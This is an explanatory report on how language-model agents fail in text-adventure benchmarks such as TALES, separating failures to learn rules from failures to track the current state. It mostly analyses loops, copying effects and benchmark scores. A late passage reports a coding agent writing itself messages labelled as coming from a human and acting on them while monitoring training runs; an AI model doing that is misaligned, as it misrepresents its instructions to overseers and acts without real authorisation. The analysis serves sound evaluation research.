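# Inductive and grounded reasoning failures in language-model agents, and why they are hard to tell apart

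## Agents, text-adventure games and the origin of the two terms

A language-model agent is a language model that acts one step at a time in an environment such as a computer desktop, a set of web services or a game. At each step, the model reads what has just happened and chooses an action. Two kinds of failure in these agents look much alike to an observer. In an inductive failure, the agent has not learned how its environment works, although earlier events gave it enough information to do so. In a grounded failure, the agent's action does not fit the current situation or the message it has just received. Knowing which failure occurred is useful for repairing an agent, since explaining a rule may do little for one that has lost track of where it is.

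The pairing of the two terms is recent. In April 2025, *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from text-adventure games, listed inductive and grounded reasoning among the skills an agent needs and used them to explain where the best models of the day got stuck. In these games, the player types short commands and reads the descriptions that come back.

### The agent loop

The task in this invented game is to put a mug in a cupboard. The opening text reads: "You are in a kitchen. On the table are a spoon and a mug. There is an open cupboard here."

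| Step | Action | What the game returns | True situation afterwards, which the agent never sees directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | take spoon | You take the spoon. | Spoon in hand, mug on table |
| 2 | take mug | Nothing happens. | Spoon in hand, mug on table |
| 3 | put spoon on table | You put the spoon on the table. | Hand empty, both on table |
| 4 | take mug | You take the mug. | Mug in hand, spoon on table |
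| 5 | put mug in cupboard | You put the mug in the cupboard. | Mug in cupboard, task complete |

The opening text and all later replies are called observations. A reply to an action is also called feedback, whether it reports a success or an error. The parser is the part of the game that turns a typed command into an action or rejects it. The history grows with every step. Before step 4, the model reads four observations and its three earlier actions; before step 100, it would read 100 observations and 99 actions. The complete record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

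This agent recovered well at step 3. Another might have kept typing "take mug" while still holding the spoon. That failure would be hard to classify, because the agent might have missed the rule that it can hold only one object, or it might have lost track of the spoon.

### Fixed rules and a changing state

The usual mathematical model of such a loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied methods from operations research to the problem of choosing good actions in a world that one sees only in part, and later work on text games took the model over. Its main ingredients are these:

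- The state sₜ is everything that is true in the environment at step t: where the player is, what the player holds, which doors are locked.
- The action aₜ is the command the agent issues.
- The transition function T gives the next state from the present state and the action: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).
- The observation oₜ is the text the agent reads. It depends on the state and on the last command, and it reveals only part of the state.

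The agent also receives a reward, rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ), which in a game is usually a change in the score. It aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the general form, T gives probabilities for the next state, and *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which presents a toolkit for generating text games, defines it that way. But *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) describes the transitions of human-written text games as mostly deterministic, and *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) uses the simple function above.

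The agent sees neither T nor s and has to work out both from the history. T stays the same throughout the game, while s can change at every step. The rule about holding one object is a statement about T: for every state s in which the hand is full, and for every object x, T(s, take x) = s. "The spoon is in the hand" is a statement about s, and it is true after steps 1 and 2 of the invented game and false after step 3. An inductive failure concerns what the agent should have worked out about T, and a grounded failure concerns s or the latest o.

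The latest observation alone is not enough for either. Côté and colleagues give the example of a player who finds a locked blue chest. What to do next depends on whether the player saw or picked up a blue key some rooms earlier, which the current description doesn't mention. Feedback can be ambiguous too. A game may reply "taken" for both a blue key and a red apple, so the reply makes sense only with the command before it.

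A language model starts with common-sense knowledge about keys, chests and kitchens from its training text, and most of T in a typical game agrees with that knowledge. The rules that depart from common sense are harder. Going north and then south may not bring the player back to the same room, and in *Zork*, the best-known game of the genre, a trapdoor locks behind the player. The model has to learn such rules from experience in the game, unless it already remembers the game from its training.

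The two unknowns also depend on each other, because an agent needs the rules to know the state after an action and needs to know the states before and after to learn a rule. An agent that had both right could still fail in a third way, by choosing its actions badly, such as by searching the wrong rooms first or wasting steps on objects it does not need.

### Why researchers use text games

These games are appealing partly because they are hard in ways that resemble real work with software. Hausknecht and colleagues give the example of a 700-word vocabulary, which yields 240 billion four-word commands. A game's parser might accept 100 million of them, and perhaps a hundred of those would change anything in the current state. Players must find those few commands, build a mental map, and notice whether an attempt to move succeeded.

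Text-adventure games help separate inductive from grounded failures because the experimenter can inspect the game's state as well as its text. In games that TextWorld generates, the software keeps an exact, structured description of the state at every step. Jericho, the collection of human-written games that Hausknecht and colleagues introduced, gives access to a tree of objects that shows where the player is and what is nearby. It can also find which of many candidate commands would have an effect, by saving the game, trying each command, checking whether the world changed, and restoring the saved position. Experimenters can't do this for an agent booking flights on the live web.

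Access to a game's internal state has limits, at least for the older games. Some changes in Jericho's games do not appear in the object tree, so the search for valid commands occasionally misses one. The full state is a large block of the simulator's memory that people cannot easily interpret. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* notes that researchers therefore often use a hash instead, a number computed from the state, which can show whether two states are identical but not how they differ.

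### What TALES contains

TALES combines 122 games from five existing frameworks. The games in the first four are synthetic, meaning researchers built or generated them for experiments. Human authors wrote the games in the fifth, Jericho, to entertain people. The walkthrough in the table is a known solution, and scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Framework | Games | Content | Average walkthrough (steps) | Best average score, April 2025 | Claude Opus 5, 2026 revision |
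| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextWorld | 10 | Cooking from a recipe | 13.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | Short games with a strict parser | 33.1 | 91.8 | 96.8 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | Household chores | 5.8 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | Elementary-school science | 41.7 | 82.3 | 95.0 |
| Jericho | 54 | Human-written adventures | 87.2 | 13.4 | 22.2 |

Nine of the sixteen TextWorldExpress games are versions of Simon Says, in which the agent only has to repeat commands. Cui and colleagues added them as an entry test, reasoning that a model that cannot follow a solution it is given is unlikely to find one on its own. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every failed command, whether the parser did not understand the command or the action was impossible, and its player can hold only one object at a time. The invented kitchen above takes both features from ALFWorld.

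The model is deliberately told only that it is playing a text-based game, that it should finish with the highest score, that it should answer with a single short phrase, and that the command "help" may be useful when it is stuck. It gets no list of valid commands and no explanation of the rules. Cui and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks that give the agent facts it would otherwise have to discover. The choice matters here because an agent that has read the rules in its prompt does not have to learn them.

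Each standard run stops after 100 steps to save money and computing time. A model normally plays every game five times, which makes 610 trajectories. In the first experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned in writing before each action, but the experimenters then discarded that reasoning and kept only the actions and observations. A rule the model had worked out at step 10 was therefore unavailable at step 11 unless it worked the rule out again from the same evidence, and its reasoning at one step sometimes contradicted its reasoning at another.

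### From four skills to three competencies

The 2025 version of TALES named four skills, using terms from psychology. Spatial reasoning covered finding paths, backtracking and locating objects. Deductive reasoning meant applying general principles to a particular setting, which an agent fails to do if it looks for lead in a kitchen freezer. This skill matters most where actions use a lot of resources or can't be undone.

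Cui and colleagues defined inductive reasoning as "the ability to draw conclusions through interactions and observations". It lets an agent derive the rules of its environment by exploring, including rules that go against general principles. They included both learning from a system's feedback and adjusting a call to a piece of software until it has the exact form the software requires. They defined grounded reasoning as "the ability to make decisions based on relevant information and current context". They compared it to situational awareness in people, and stressed that an agent with a long history must pick out what is still relevant to the present state.

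These two definitions overlap. Learning from feedback falls under the first and attending to relevant information falls under the second, but feedback is surely relevant information. The paper itself remarks that grounded failures were more ambiguous to classify than the others.

In their 2026 revision, Cui and colleagues replaced the four skills with three competencies. Rule Learning means working out the environment's unstated rules by interacting with it, which they liken to inductive reasoning. Situated Awareness means keeping actions consistent with the current state and the latest feedback. Its name comes from the first version's comparison with situational awareness. Strategic Action means choosing well among the available actions, given the goal and a limited number of steps, and is close to what the first version called deduction. Spatial reasoning is no longer listed separately.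 Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning showed Strategic Action mostly early in a game, when the model was deciding what to examine, and the other two competencies mainly later.

The new names seem better for measurement. "Inductive" describes a form of inference inside the model, which no transcript shows directly. A program can, however, check whether an agent kept breaking a rule after the game had given it the evidence, and the revision does use a program to count failures. The change is incomplete, because the appendices on hand-labelled failures keep the four old names.

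The rest of this report uses the older pair of terms, with somewhat tighter meanings. In an inductive failure, the agent acts as if it doesn't know a rule of the environment, even though earlier actions and feedback gave enough evidence for it. This corresponds to a Rule Learning failure. In a grounded failure, the agent acts in a way that doesn't fit the current state of the world or the feedback it just received. This corresponds to a Situated Awareness failure.

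### Where scores stand

The strongest models score so close to the maximum on the synthetic games that these games can measure little further improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 100.0 on TextWorld and ALFWorld, 96.8 on TextWorldExpress and 96.3 on ScienceWorld. Weaker models still fail often on these games, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completes none of the ALFWorld games. Claude Opus 5 scores only 63.9 on TALES overall because the overall score is an average over games, and 44% of them are from Jericho.

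On Jericho, the number of steps makes a large difference to scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averages 24.9 at 100 steps and 66.9 at 500, while Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 57.0 at 500. A walkthrough collects 95.8 within 500 steps, but it follows a known solution, so its score doesn't show how well a human newcomer would do. In these longer runs, Cui and colleagues blocked the commands for saving, restoring and undoing, so the models could not use them to reverse a mistake.

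Scores vary widely from game to game. GPT-6 Astra gets the full score on 18 of the 54 games, but only 10.0 on *Sorcerer* and 11.7 on *Spellbreaker*, although the walkthrough earns the full score on both. Progress on the first *Zork* has been fast. OpenAI's older o3 model scored 13.3 in 100 steps and only 20.9 in 1,000, while Claude Opus 5.5 now averages 100.0 in 500 steps.

*Zork* is also the game that models are most likely to remember. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a grue, a monster from *Zork*, before the word had appeared in the game's text, and Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that playthroughs were in its training data. A model that recalls a game's rules has no need to infer them, so high scores on famous games are weak evidence that it can learn rules. They therefore also tried GPT-6 Astra on *Break-In*, a less documented game outside the benchmark, with the built-in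 hints switched off. At step 177, the model's reasoning connected a red hat with the red comb of a cockerel that guards a chicken coop. The model put on the hat at step 217, and the cockerel let it in at step 231. This looks like a real inference, but it is one puzzle in one run, and it doesn't show how much of the 66.9 on Jericho came from memory.

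## Inductive failure: not learning a rule from what has already happened

A bad action on its own doesn't show an inductive failure. Whether the agent should have known better depends on what it had already seen, so the diagnosis rests on three conditions:

- The evidence was in the history that the model read before it acted.
- The evidence was sufficient to infer the rule.
- The agent acted as if the rule were unknown.

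It is usually easy to check whether the model had the evidence. But developers often trim an agent's history to save money, so the saved trajectory can include messages the model could no longer read. This is not a problem in TALES's standard runs, where the model can read all 100 steps.

It is harder to judge whether the agent had enough evidence to learn a rule. One reply of "You can't go that way" is enough to show that a room has no exit to the north, but "Nothing happens" has many possible explanations. When Cui and colleagues labelled transcripts by hand, they mostly reserved the inductive label for actions that had already drawn negative feedback in a nearly identical state. They did not count a repeat if the state had changed in an important way since the first attempt, unless the parser had rejected the command. This exception makes sense because a command that the parser can't read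 in one room will normally fail in the next one too.

The condition about behaviour includes "as if" because a transcript shows only what the agent did, and an agent can break a rule it can state. All three conditions can therefore hold even if the model learned the rule.

### The 36 prayers

Cui and colleagues illustrate inductive failure with a run of *Zork I* by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model typed "pray", and the game replied, "If you pray enough, your prayers may be answered." The model kept typing "pray" and getting the same reply for 36 steps, more than a third of a standard run. Cui and colleagues comment that most reasonable players would have moved on long before.

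The evidence was in the history, but it is much less clear that it was sufficient. The game's reply was an invitation to repeat the action, and the game never refused it. Read strictly, the labelling criterion requires negative feedback, and this game never gave any. The only sign of failure was that the promised answer did not come.

How much that silence proves depends on what the player expected. Suppose a player starts with even odds that the line is a literal hint, and thinks that, if it is, each prayer has probability p of working. After n unanswered prayers, the odds that the line is a literal hint are (1 − p)ⁿ to 1. If p is one in five, the probability that it is a literal hint falls to about 10% after ten prayers and about 1 in 3,000 after 36. If p is one in fifty, that probability is still about a third after 36.

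Prayer works in *Zork I* only at the altar in the temple, where it moves the player to the forest. Everywhere else the game gives the stock reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have learned that rule by praying in the wrong room, however many times it tried. It could have learned at most that repeating the command there did nothing.

The first few prayers seem a sensible test and the last twenty or so a failure, though there is no sharp line between them. Even the late prayers might be a failure of strategy more than of learning, since a player who still gave the hint a one-in-three chance would do better to explore a few rooms and come back to it. Where the line is drawn also affects the statistics, because Cui and colleagues count every repeated step in a loop as a separate failure. One misread sentence can add dozens of failures to a model's total.

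### When the agent has not yet seen enough

Repeating a command is sometimes good play. Killing the troll in *Zork I* often takes several identical attacks, because the result of each blow is partly random. Trying a locked door again is reasonable after finding a key. An observer who counts repeated commands without looking at the game state will mistake both for a failure to learn.

An agent can also lack evidence because it never ran a test that would have provided it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran Google's Gemma 2 models on 64 bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. Each problem lasted 50 steps. On average, the model with 2 billion parameters tried only 40% of the buttons, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. The models settled early on the best button they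 had found and mostly stopped trying new ones.

These agents did not know which button was best, but they had not overlooked anything in their history. When Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every button once at the start, the largest model performed almost as well as a standard algorithm that they treat as optimal. So the model could use the evidence once it had it, but it did not collect enough of it on its own. That is nearer to a Strategic Action failure than to an inductive one. In *UltraHorizon*, a benchmark of hidden rules, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a related pattern that they call in-context locking, in which agents hold on to early assumptions and explore only a narrow range of familiar actions.

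### When the agent remembers the game

A different problem is that memory can hide an inability to learn. In the 500-step runs on *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra wrote "I know the classic walkthrough" and averaged 85.7% of the maximum score. An observer who counts broken rules would credit such an agent with learning that it never had to do.

A memorized list of commands may stop working, however, once the player loses an object or ends up in the wrong room. Cui and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra also recovered after setbacks, which is better evidence of adaptation than its score. Recovery still doesn't show that the model learned a rule, because a model that also remembered the map and the puzzles could work out a new route without inferring any rule from its own experience.

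Memory can also make an agent look worse at learning than it is. It might repeat a failed command because it remembers the command working in another version of the game or later in the story. The history then contains good evidence against the command, but the remembered success is a reason to discount that evidence.

Agents can get stuck in loops even when playthroughs of the game were probably in their training data. In the 2025 runs of *Zork I*, Cui and colleagues saw many of the stronger agents repeat failed actions or circle between the same locations. Some spent a long time trying to open a door after they had already found another way round.

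### Loops on Jericho

In Jericho's human-written games, models seem to learn from their immediate situation but not retain what they learn. Cui and colleagues measured how often the parser rejected a command and how many trajectories contained an action cycle, in which the agent repeats a sequence of actions.

| Models | Actions that cause a parser error | Trajectories with an action cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
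| Without thinking | 9.7% | 52.4% |
| With thinking | 6.9% | 51.2% |

The models usually word commands correctly, and those that reason before acting do so more often. But about half of all trajectories contain a cycle, whether or not the model reasons first. An agent may correct a command that the parser has just rejected and still later repeat a course of action that made no progress.

The two columns can't be compared directly, because one is the share of actions that cause parser errors and the other is the share of trajectories that contain at least one cycle. A parser-error rate of 9.7% means almost ten errors in a 100-step run, so wording errors aren't rare. A model may also know from its training how text-adventure commands usually look, so the low rate doesn't prove that it learned during the run. A fall in the error rate over the course of a run would be better evidence of learning.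 Thinking cuts parser errors by more than a quarter but barely changes the share of trajectories with cycles, which suggests that the two failures have different causes.

Loops also seem to predict how much a model gains from more steps. Cui and colleagues compared seven models' scores on Jericho after 100 steps and after 300. Models with more Rule Learning failures on the other frameworks tended to gain less from the extra steps (rank correlation −0.82). Seven models is a small sample, but the result is consistent with agents spending the extra steps in loops.

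In a 1,000-step run of *Zork I*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off repeatedly issued the command "quit" after step 479. Cui and colleagues call this a catastrophic inductive failure. The model still finished with a slightly higher score than the thinking version, 16.9% against 15.3%, because it had collected its points before the loop began.

### Why agents repeat what has just failed

*Playing With AI* (2026) reports that chatbots playing *Zork* often repeated mistakes later in the same attempt and in following ones. It attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It also offers a simpler possibility, that models have trouble using information from the middle of a long text, so a failure dozens of moves ago has little effect on the next choice. Neither explanation fits the 36 prayers well, because the last failure was always one line above.

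A language model might also repeat an action simply because the text of that action is in front of it. Models tend to continue patterns in their input, and a transcript with a failed command in it contains a pattern to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models. Gumaan recorded the probability that a model would write a particular faulty command before the attempt, and again after the command and its error message had entered the history. The difference in log-probability is the corrective gain:

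G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

Here a is the faulty command, C is the history before the attempt, o is the error message, and π is the probability that the model assigns to writing a. G is positive if the model learns from the error, but it was negative for all six models. In a simulated office with twelve software tools, the probability of the faulty command among four candidates rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

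Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. A repeat was still far more likely than before the attempt. By this comparison, the presence of the command's text accounts for 83% of the effect, and the information that the command failed has little influence either way. Further failures of the same command made another repeat even more likely, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change that probability.

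*Zork*'s reply to a prayer fits this mechanism well. Gumaan found that error messages that quote the failed command increase repetition, and the game's reply contains the word "pray". After ten prayers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's history contained the word twenty times, ten from the model's commands and ten from the game's replies. If this mechanism explains the repetition, the model need not have had any belief about whether praying would work.

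Pure copying is unlikely to explain most loops in the strongest models, because the effect seems to weaken as models get larger. Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger model showed a weaker effect. Schmied and colleagues saw a similar decline when they filled the history of a bandit problem with repeats of one button. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Nobody has measured how much pure copying remains in models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

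A milder form of imitation appears in somewhat larger models. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, propose that a model treats its own earlier replies as examples to follow, like worked examples in a prompt. They examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. A word in a new reply drew heavily on words at about the same position in previous replies. As the history grew, the models' attention to their own replies rose, while attention to the environment's messages stayed roughly level.

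They also tested the agent with part of its history removed. One method kept only the last six rounds. Another let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to one. The scores below are averages over eight environments, including ALFWorld.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
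| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

All three models did better with less history. If they had been drawing important rules from their early steps, losing those steps should have hurt them. Apparently, keeping the old replies hurt them more than keeping the old evidence helped. The pattern has exceptions, such as GPT-4o-mini on ALFWorld, which scored 62.0 with its full history and 54.5 with periodic clearing.

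Gumaan got a very different result from deleting failures. With the standard history, 31% of a small model's failed actions exactly copied an earlier failed one. When Gumaan removed each failed step before the next attempt, the figure rose to 80%. The two findings are compatible. Gumaan's model always wrote the most probable next word, so restoring the history from before the mistake reproduced the mistake. Wan and colleagues deleted older rounds and let the model choose its words with some randomness, which can break a loop. TALES keeps the full history and sets that randomness to zero wherever a model allows it, so some of its cycles may come from the experiment's settings.

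Preventing a model from repeating failed commands can reduce repetition without teaching it the rule. Gumaan also blocked the model from writing any command that had already failed, which cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%. The model still solved 42% of its tasks, the same as without the block, because it made other mistakes instead.

### When the agent knows the rule and breaks it

A model can have the right information and still choose the wrong action, which Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. They asked the largest Gemma 2 model to write out the standard bandit algorithm, use it to calculate the value of each button, and press the button with the highest value. The model calculated the right button to press 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried.

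*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases closer to a text game's blocked exit, in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In queries separate from its choice of move, the researchers asked it about the same position, including what would happen if it moved in each direction.

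Three cases don't establish how common this is, and a model that answers correctly when asked separately about a wall may not have used that information when choosing a move. But a broader measurement gives similar evidence. Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preferred action as its reasoning unfolded, and found that it switched from a good action to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these switches, the model answered all six questions about the current state correctly both before and after, so it had not become confused about where it was or what surrounded it.

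Their grid was fully visible, so the model had little to learn from experience, and the gap they found is as much about the current state as about any rule. The same test would work for a learned rule. An experimenter could stop an agent just before it repeats a failed command and ask what the command will do. If the agent predicts success, it has probably not learned the rule. If it predicts failure and repeats the command anyway, explaining the rule again is unlikely to help. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote no reasoning between its prayers, so we can't tell from its transcript whether it expected the 36th to work.

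## Grounded failure: acting against the current state or the latest feedback

An agent that knows every rule of its environment can still fail if it is mistaken about the current situation. A grounded failure can concern either the state of the world or the latest feedback. Most feedback reports something about the state, so an agent that gets one wrong often gets the other wrong too, though it can get just one wrong.

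Suppose an agent in the invented kitchen walks out to the hallway and switches on a lamp. The game prints, "The lamp is now on." The agent correctly concludes from this that it has light, but then tries to open the kitchen cupboard because it has lost track of where it is.

Now suppose the agent is in the kitchen with an empty hand, knows that the mug is on the table, and types "grab mug". The game replies that "grab" is not a recognized word. The agent then types "go to table", as though the mug had been out of reach. It is right about the state of the room, but its action doesn't address the error message, which was about wording.

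An agent that misreads a message can soon form a false picture of the state. Cui and colleagues saw agents in ScienceWorld word a pick-up command badly, receive an error, and leave the room without trying again. Such an agent may later try to use an object it never picked up. In 2025 they counted ignoring the error as an inductive failure, because their definition of inductive reasoning included learning from feedback. Under the 2026 definitions it fits better with Situated Awareness, because the agent had just read the message.

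An action can also conflict with the state without being a failure. An agent looking for a mug may open an empty drawer when it had no way to know from its history that the drawer was empty. As with rules, the action is a failure only if the agent had enough evidence to avoid it. This matters when experimenters judge actions with a simulator, because the simulator's record includes the contents of every unopened drawer.

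The definition is again about what the agent does, because an agent can correctly report that a wall blocks its way and still walk towards it.

### The comparison with situation awareness

Situation awareness is a term from the study of people who operate complex equipment, such as pilots. Mica Endsley, a researcher in that field, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. The table shows each level for a pilot and for the agent in the invented kitchen, when the agent is holding the spoon and has just failed to take the mug.

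| Level | Pilot | Agent in the kitchen | Does it require the environment's rules? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceiving | Sees another aircraft and its position | Reads "Nothing happens" | No |
| Understanding | Recognizes that the aircraft is a threat | Realizes that the mug is still on the table and the spoon still in its hand | Often |
| Projecting | Expects an attack | Expects "take mug" to fail until its hand is empty | Yes |

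A language model with a complete history receives every word of every observation, unlike a pilot, who may never look at the right instrument. If the model fails at the level of perception, the observation had too little influence on what it did next.

Understanding often requires rules because no single message describes the whole state. The game reports once that the player has taken the spoon and may never mention it again. To know ten steps later that the spoon is still in its hand, the agent has to assume that objects stay where they are until something moves them. In the notation used earlier, the agent keeps an estimate ŝ of the state and updates it with its own version of the rules, T̂:

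ŝₜ₊₁ = T̂(ŝₜ, aₜ)

It then corrects the estimate using the next observation. If T̂ is wrong, ŝ can become wrong even though the agent has read every message correctly. For example, a player who assumes that going north and then south always leads back to the same room will sometimes be mistaken about where they are because that rule is false.

Projecting means applying the transition function T, so it requires the rules. Situation awareness in Endsley's full sense therefore includes much of what an agent gains by learning rules. Endsley similarly argues that experience gives human operators mental models that help them understand and predict, while newcomers have to rely on limited attention and memory.

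The TALES definition of Situated Awareness is narrower and requires only that actions fit the current state and the latest feedback. Meeting it still takes some projection, because an agent needs some idea of what an action would do to recognize that the action doesn't fit. A failure is therefore most clearly grounded when the only rule involved is so ordinary that the agent almost certainly knows it.

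### The red wire

Cui and colleagues give an example that comes close to this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning before each action, was playing a ScienceWorld task about boiling. In the workshop, it read a list of objects on a table, including a battery, a switch and a red wire. It then went through the hallway to the kitchen, where it used a lighter on some lead and got the feedback that the lead had warmed a little. Its next command was "take red wire", but the wire was still in the workshop.

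The command conflicts with the agent's location, which the game had reported in the second-to-last message. It doesn't conflict with the last message, which was about the lead, so this is a failure about the world state.

The model probably treated the workshop's objects as still within reach. It is unlikely to have been missing a rule, because the only one it needed was that a player can't pick up something in another room, and it had already walked between rooms to fetch and use things. It presumably didn't think it was already carrying the wire either, since it would then have had no reason to take it.

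The way the game reports a move may have contributed. When the model entered the kitchen, the game's output confirmed the move but did not describe the room, so the list from the workshop was still the latest room description in the steps that Cui and colleagues print. An agent that relied on the latest list of objects would have used the wrong one. The command "look around", which makes ScienceWorld describe the current room, would have given it the right list with one more step.

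*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking an agent's actions before they take effect. It identifies two conditions that make agents overlook what they have already read. The relevant fact may be many steps back, or it may be in a form that is easy to miss, such as buried in a long reply or only implied. Distance explains little in this example, because the report of the move was so recent. The form of the report may explain more, since "You move to the kitchen" only implies that the workshop's objects are now out of reach.

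Older information can also interfere with newer information. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), describes this effect, called proactive interference, as much stronger in language models than in people. The TALES setup may have made it worse, because any note in the model's reasoning that the wire was now two rooms away would have been gone by the next step. Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often relied on outdated or incorrect facts about the game, especially late in a run.

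The red wire fits the definition of a grounded failure better than it fits the criterion that Cui and colleagues used to label transcripts. Their criterion covers attempts to interact with things that no observation or feedback had mentioned, which people usually call hallucination, but the game had mentioned the red wire. Their 2025 discussion of *Zork I* includes both hallucinated actions and attempts to use objects seen in another location. The difference between these errors matters for fixing them, because a reminder of the current room and its contents should help an agent with outdated information, but an agent that invents objects may ignore the reminder too.

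Cui and colleagues labeled a similar mistake a spatial failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku had walked from the kitchen through the hallway to the workshop. It then typed "go kitchen", although the workshop's only door led to the hallway. Like the attempt to take the wire, this command would have worked in another room but not in the agent's current one. The 2026 version has no spatial category, and such a command seems to belong under Situated Awareness.

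Mistakes of this sort usually do little harm. Trying to take an absent wire wastes one step, and the game's reply gives the agent a chance to correct itself. This may be why Situated Awareness failures on the other frameworks predicted how much a model would gain from extra steps on Jericho much less well than Rule Learning failures did. The rank correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance with so few models.

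### Imagined transcripts

Some later Claude models failed in a much more damaging way. After their first command, they wrote the game's reply themselves, then another command, another reply, and so on, and took the invented observations as fact. Cui and colleagues audited 1,100 responses from Claude Opus 4.8 and found this behavior in 478 (43%). On matched games, the mean peak score fell from 38.9% to 5.3%.

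In the invented kitchen, such an agent might type "take spoon" and then write, in the same response, that it found a key under the spoon and used it to open a locked drawer. The game has no key or drawer, so if the agent then tries to search the drawer, it is acting on a state that never existed.

An agent might also infer a rule from its invented transcript, for example, that small keys open drawers in this game. The inference would be reasonable if the transcript were real, so the fault would lie in the evidence rather than the induction.

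Searching the imaginary drawer is a grounded failure under the definition, and the agent had the information to avoid it. TALES presents the game's messages as user turns and records the model's output as assistant turns, so the model could have used these roles to check that no message from the game had mentioned a key. Distinguishing what one has observed from what one has made up is one of the most basic parts of situation awareness.

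The invention itself is harder to classify. The model wrote its second command before the game had replied to the first, so it had no new feedback to ignore. Instead, it had failed to wait for the reply. A language model continues the text it is given, and a command in a game transcript is normally followed by the game's reply. Chat models are trained to end their turn after the command, but these models often did not.

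The fix also suggests a fault in the interface. Cui and colleagues gave Claude models released after Opus 4.6 an action tool for submitting commands in a structured form, added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to use it, and sent only the submitted command to the game. The tool gave no information about the game's rules or state. Using the tool, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved perfect average scores on TextWorld and ALFWorld, which would be unlikely if it were generally unable to keep track of a room and what it was carrying.

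One might suspect that the tool simply makes the games easier. Cui and colleagues checked this by running Claude Opus 4.6, which normally played without the tool, both ways:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextWorldExpress | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Jericho | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| TALES overall | 60.4 | 61.2 |

Scores on TextWorld and ALFWorld were 100.0 in both settings. The overall difference of 0.8 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.4 between runs without the tool. The tool therefore seems to provide little benefit to a model that already stops after one command.

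But the interface cannot be the only cause, because other models played through the same plain-text interface without needing the tool. Claude Opus 5.5 no longer needs it either, and played its 500-step Jericho runs with plain-text commands. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 in its own 500-step runs, but it used an action tool, so the two models were not tested under the same conditions.

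The imagined transcripts seem best described as an interface fault that produces grounded failures. Repairs should start with the interface, since adding one sentence and a tool takes much less work than retraining. Any measurement of how well a model tracks its situation should keep these runs separate, because otherwise the count of grounded failures will largely reflect whether the model stopped writing at the right point.

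An action tool may not prevent every failure of this kind. *Edward James Young's Shortform* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes invented user messages while it monitored training runs on its own. Between checks, it wrote itself a message labelled as coming from a human and then acted on it, even though it already works through tools. Young's report covers a few days of observation by two people and doesn't give a frequency. The invented text was an instruction, so the mistake was about what the user wanted and may need a different remedy from an invented observation.

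### Other meanings of "grounding"

Other researchers use "grounding" for abilities that only partly overlap with the one in TALES. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of text-based environments, defines action grounding as inferring the constraints on an action from the environment's state. The agent has to work out whether an action is possible, what it requires first, and whether it needs more than one agent.

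In one example, an agent is instructed to clear a workbench that has a coffee mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain on it. The agent can lift the mug, but the spool exceeds its load limit, so it needs a partner to move it. It also needs a cloth to remove the stain. The instruction includes none of this information.

Action grounding in this sense combines facts about the state with rules. The spool's weight is part of the state. The rule is that an agent i cannot lift an object x alone if the object is heavier than the agent's limit:

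weight(x) > Cₘₐₓ(i)

An agent could read the weight correctly and still make the wrong move because it didn't know the limit. The cloth example also involves a rule, since the "clean" action is available only while the agent is holding the cloth. If the agent has to discover such rules by trial and error, action grounding is very close to induction. If it already knows them from common sense or a description, it only has to apply them to the objects in front of it, which the first version of TALES would have called deduction.

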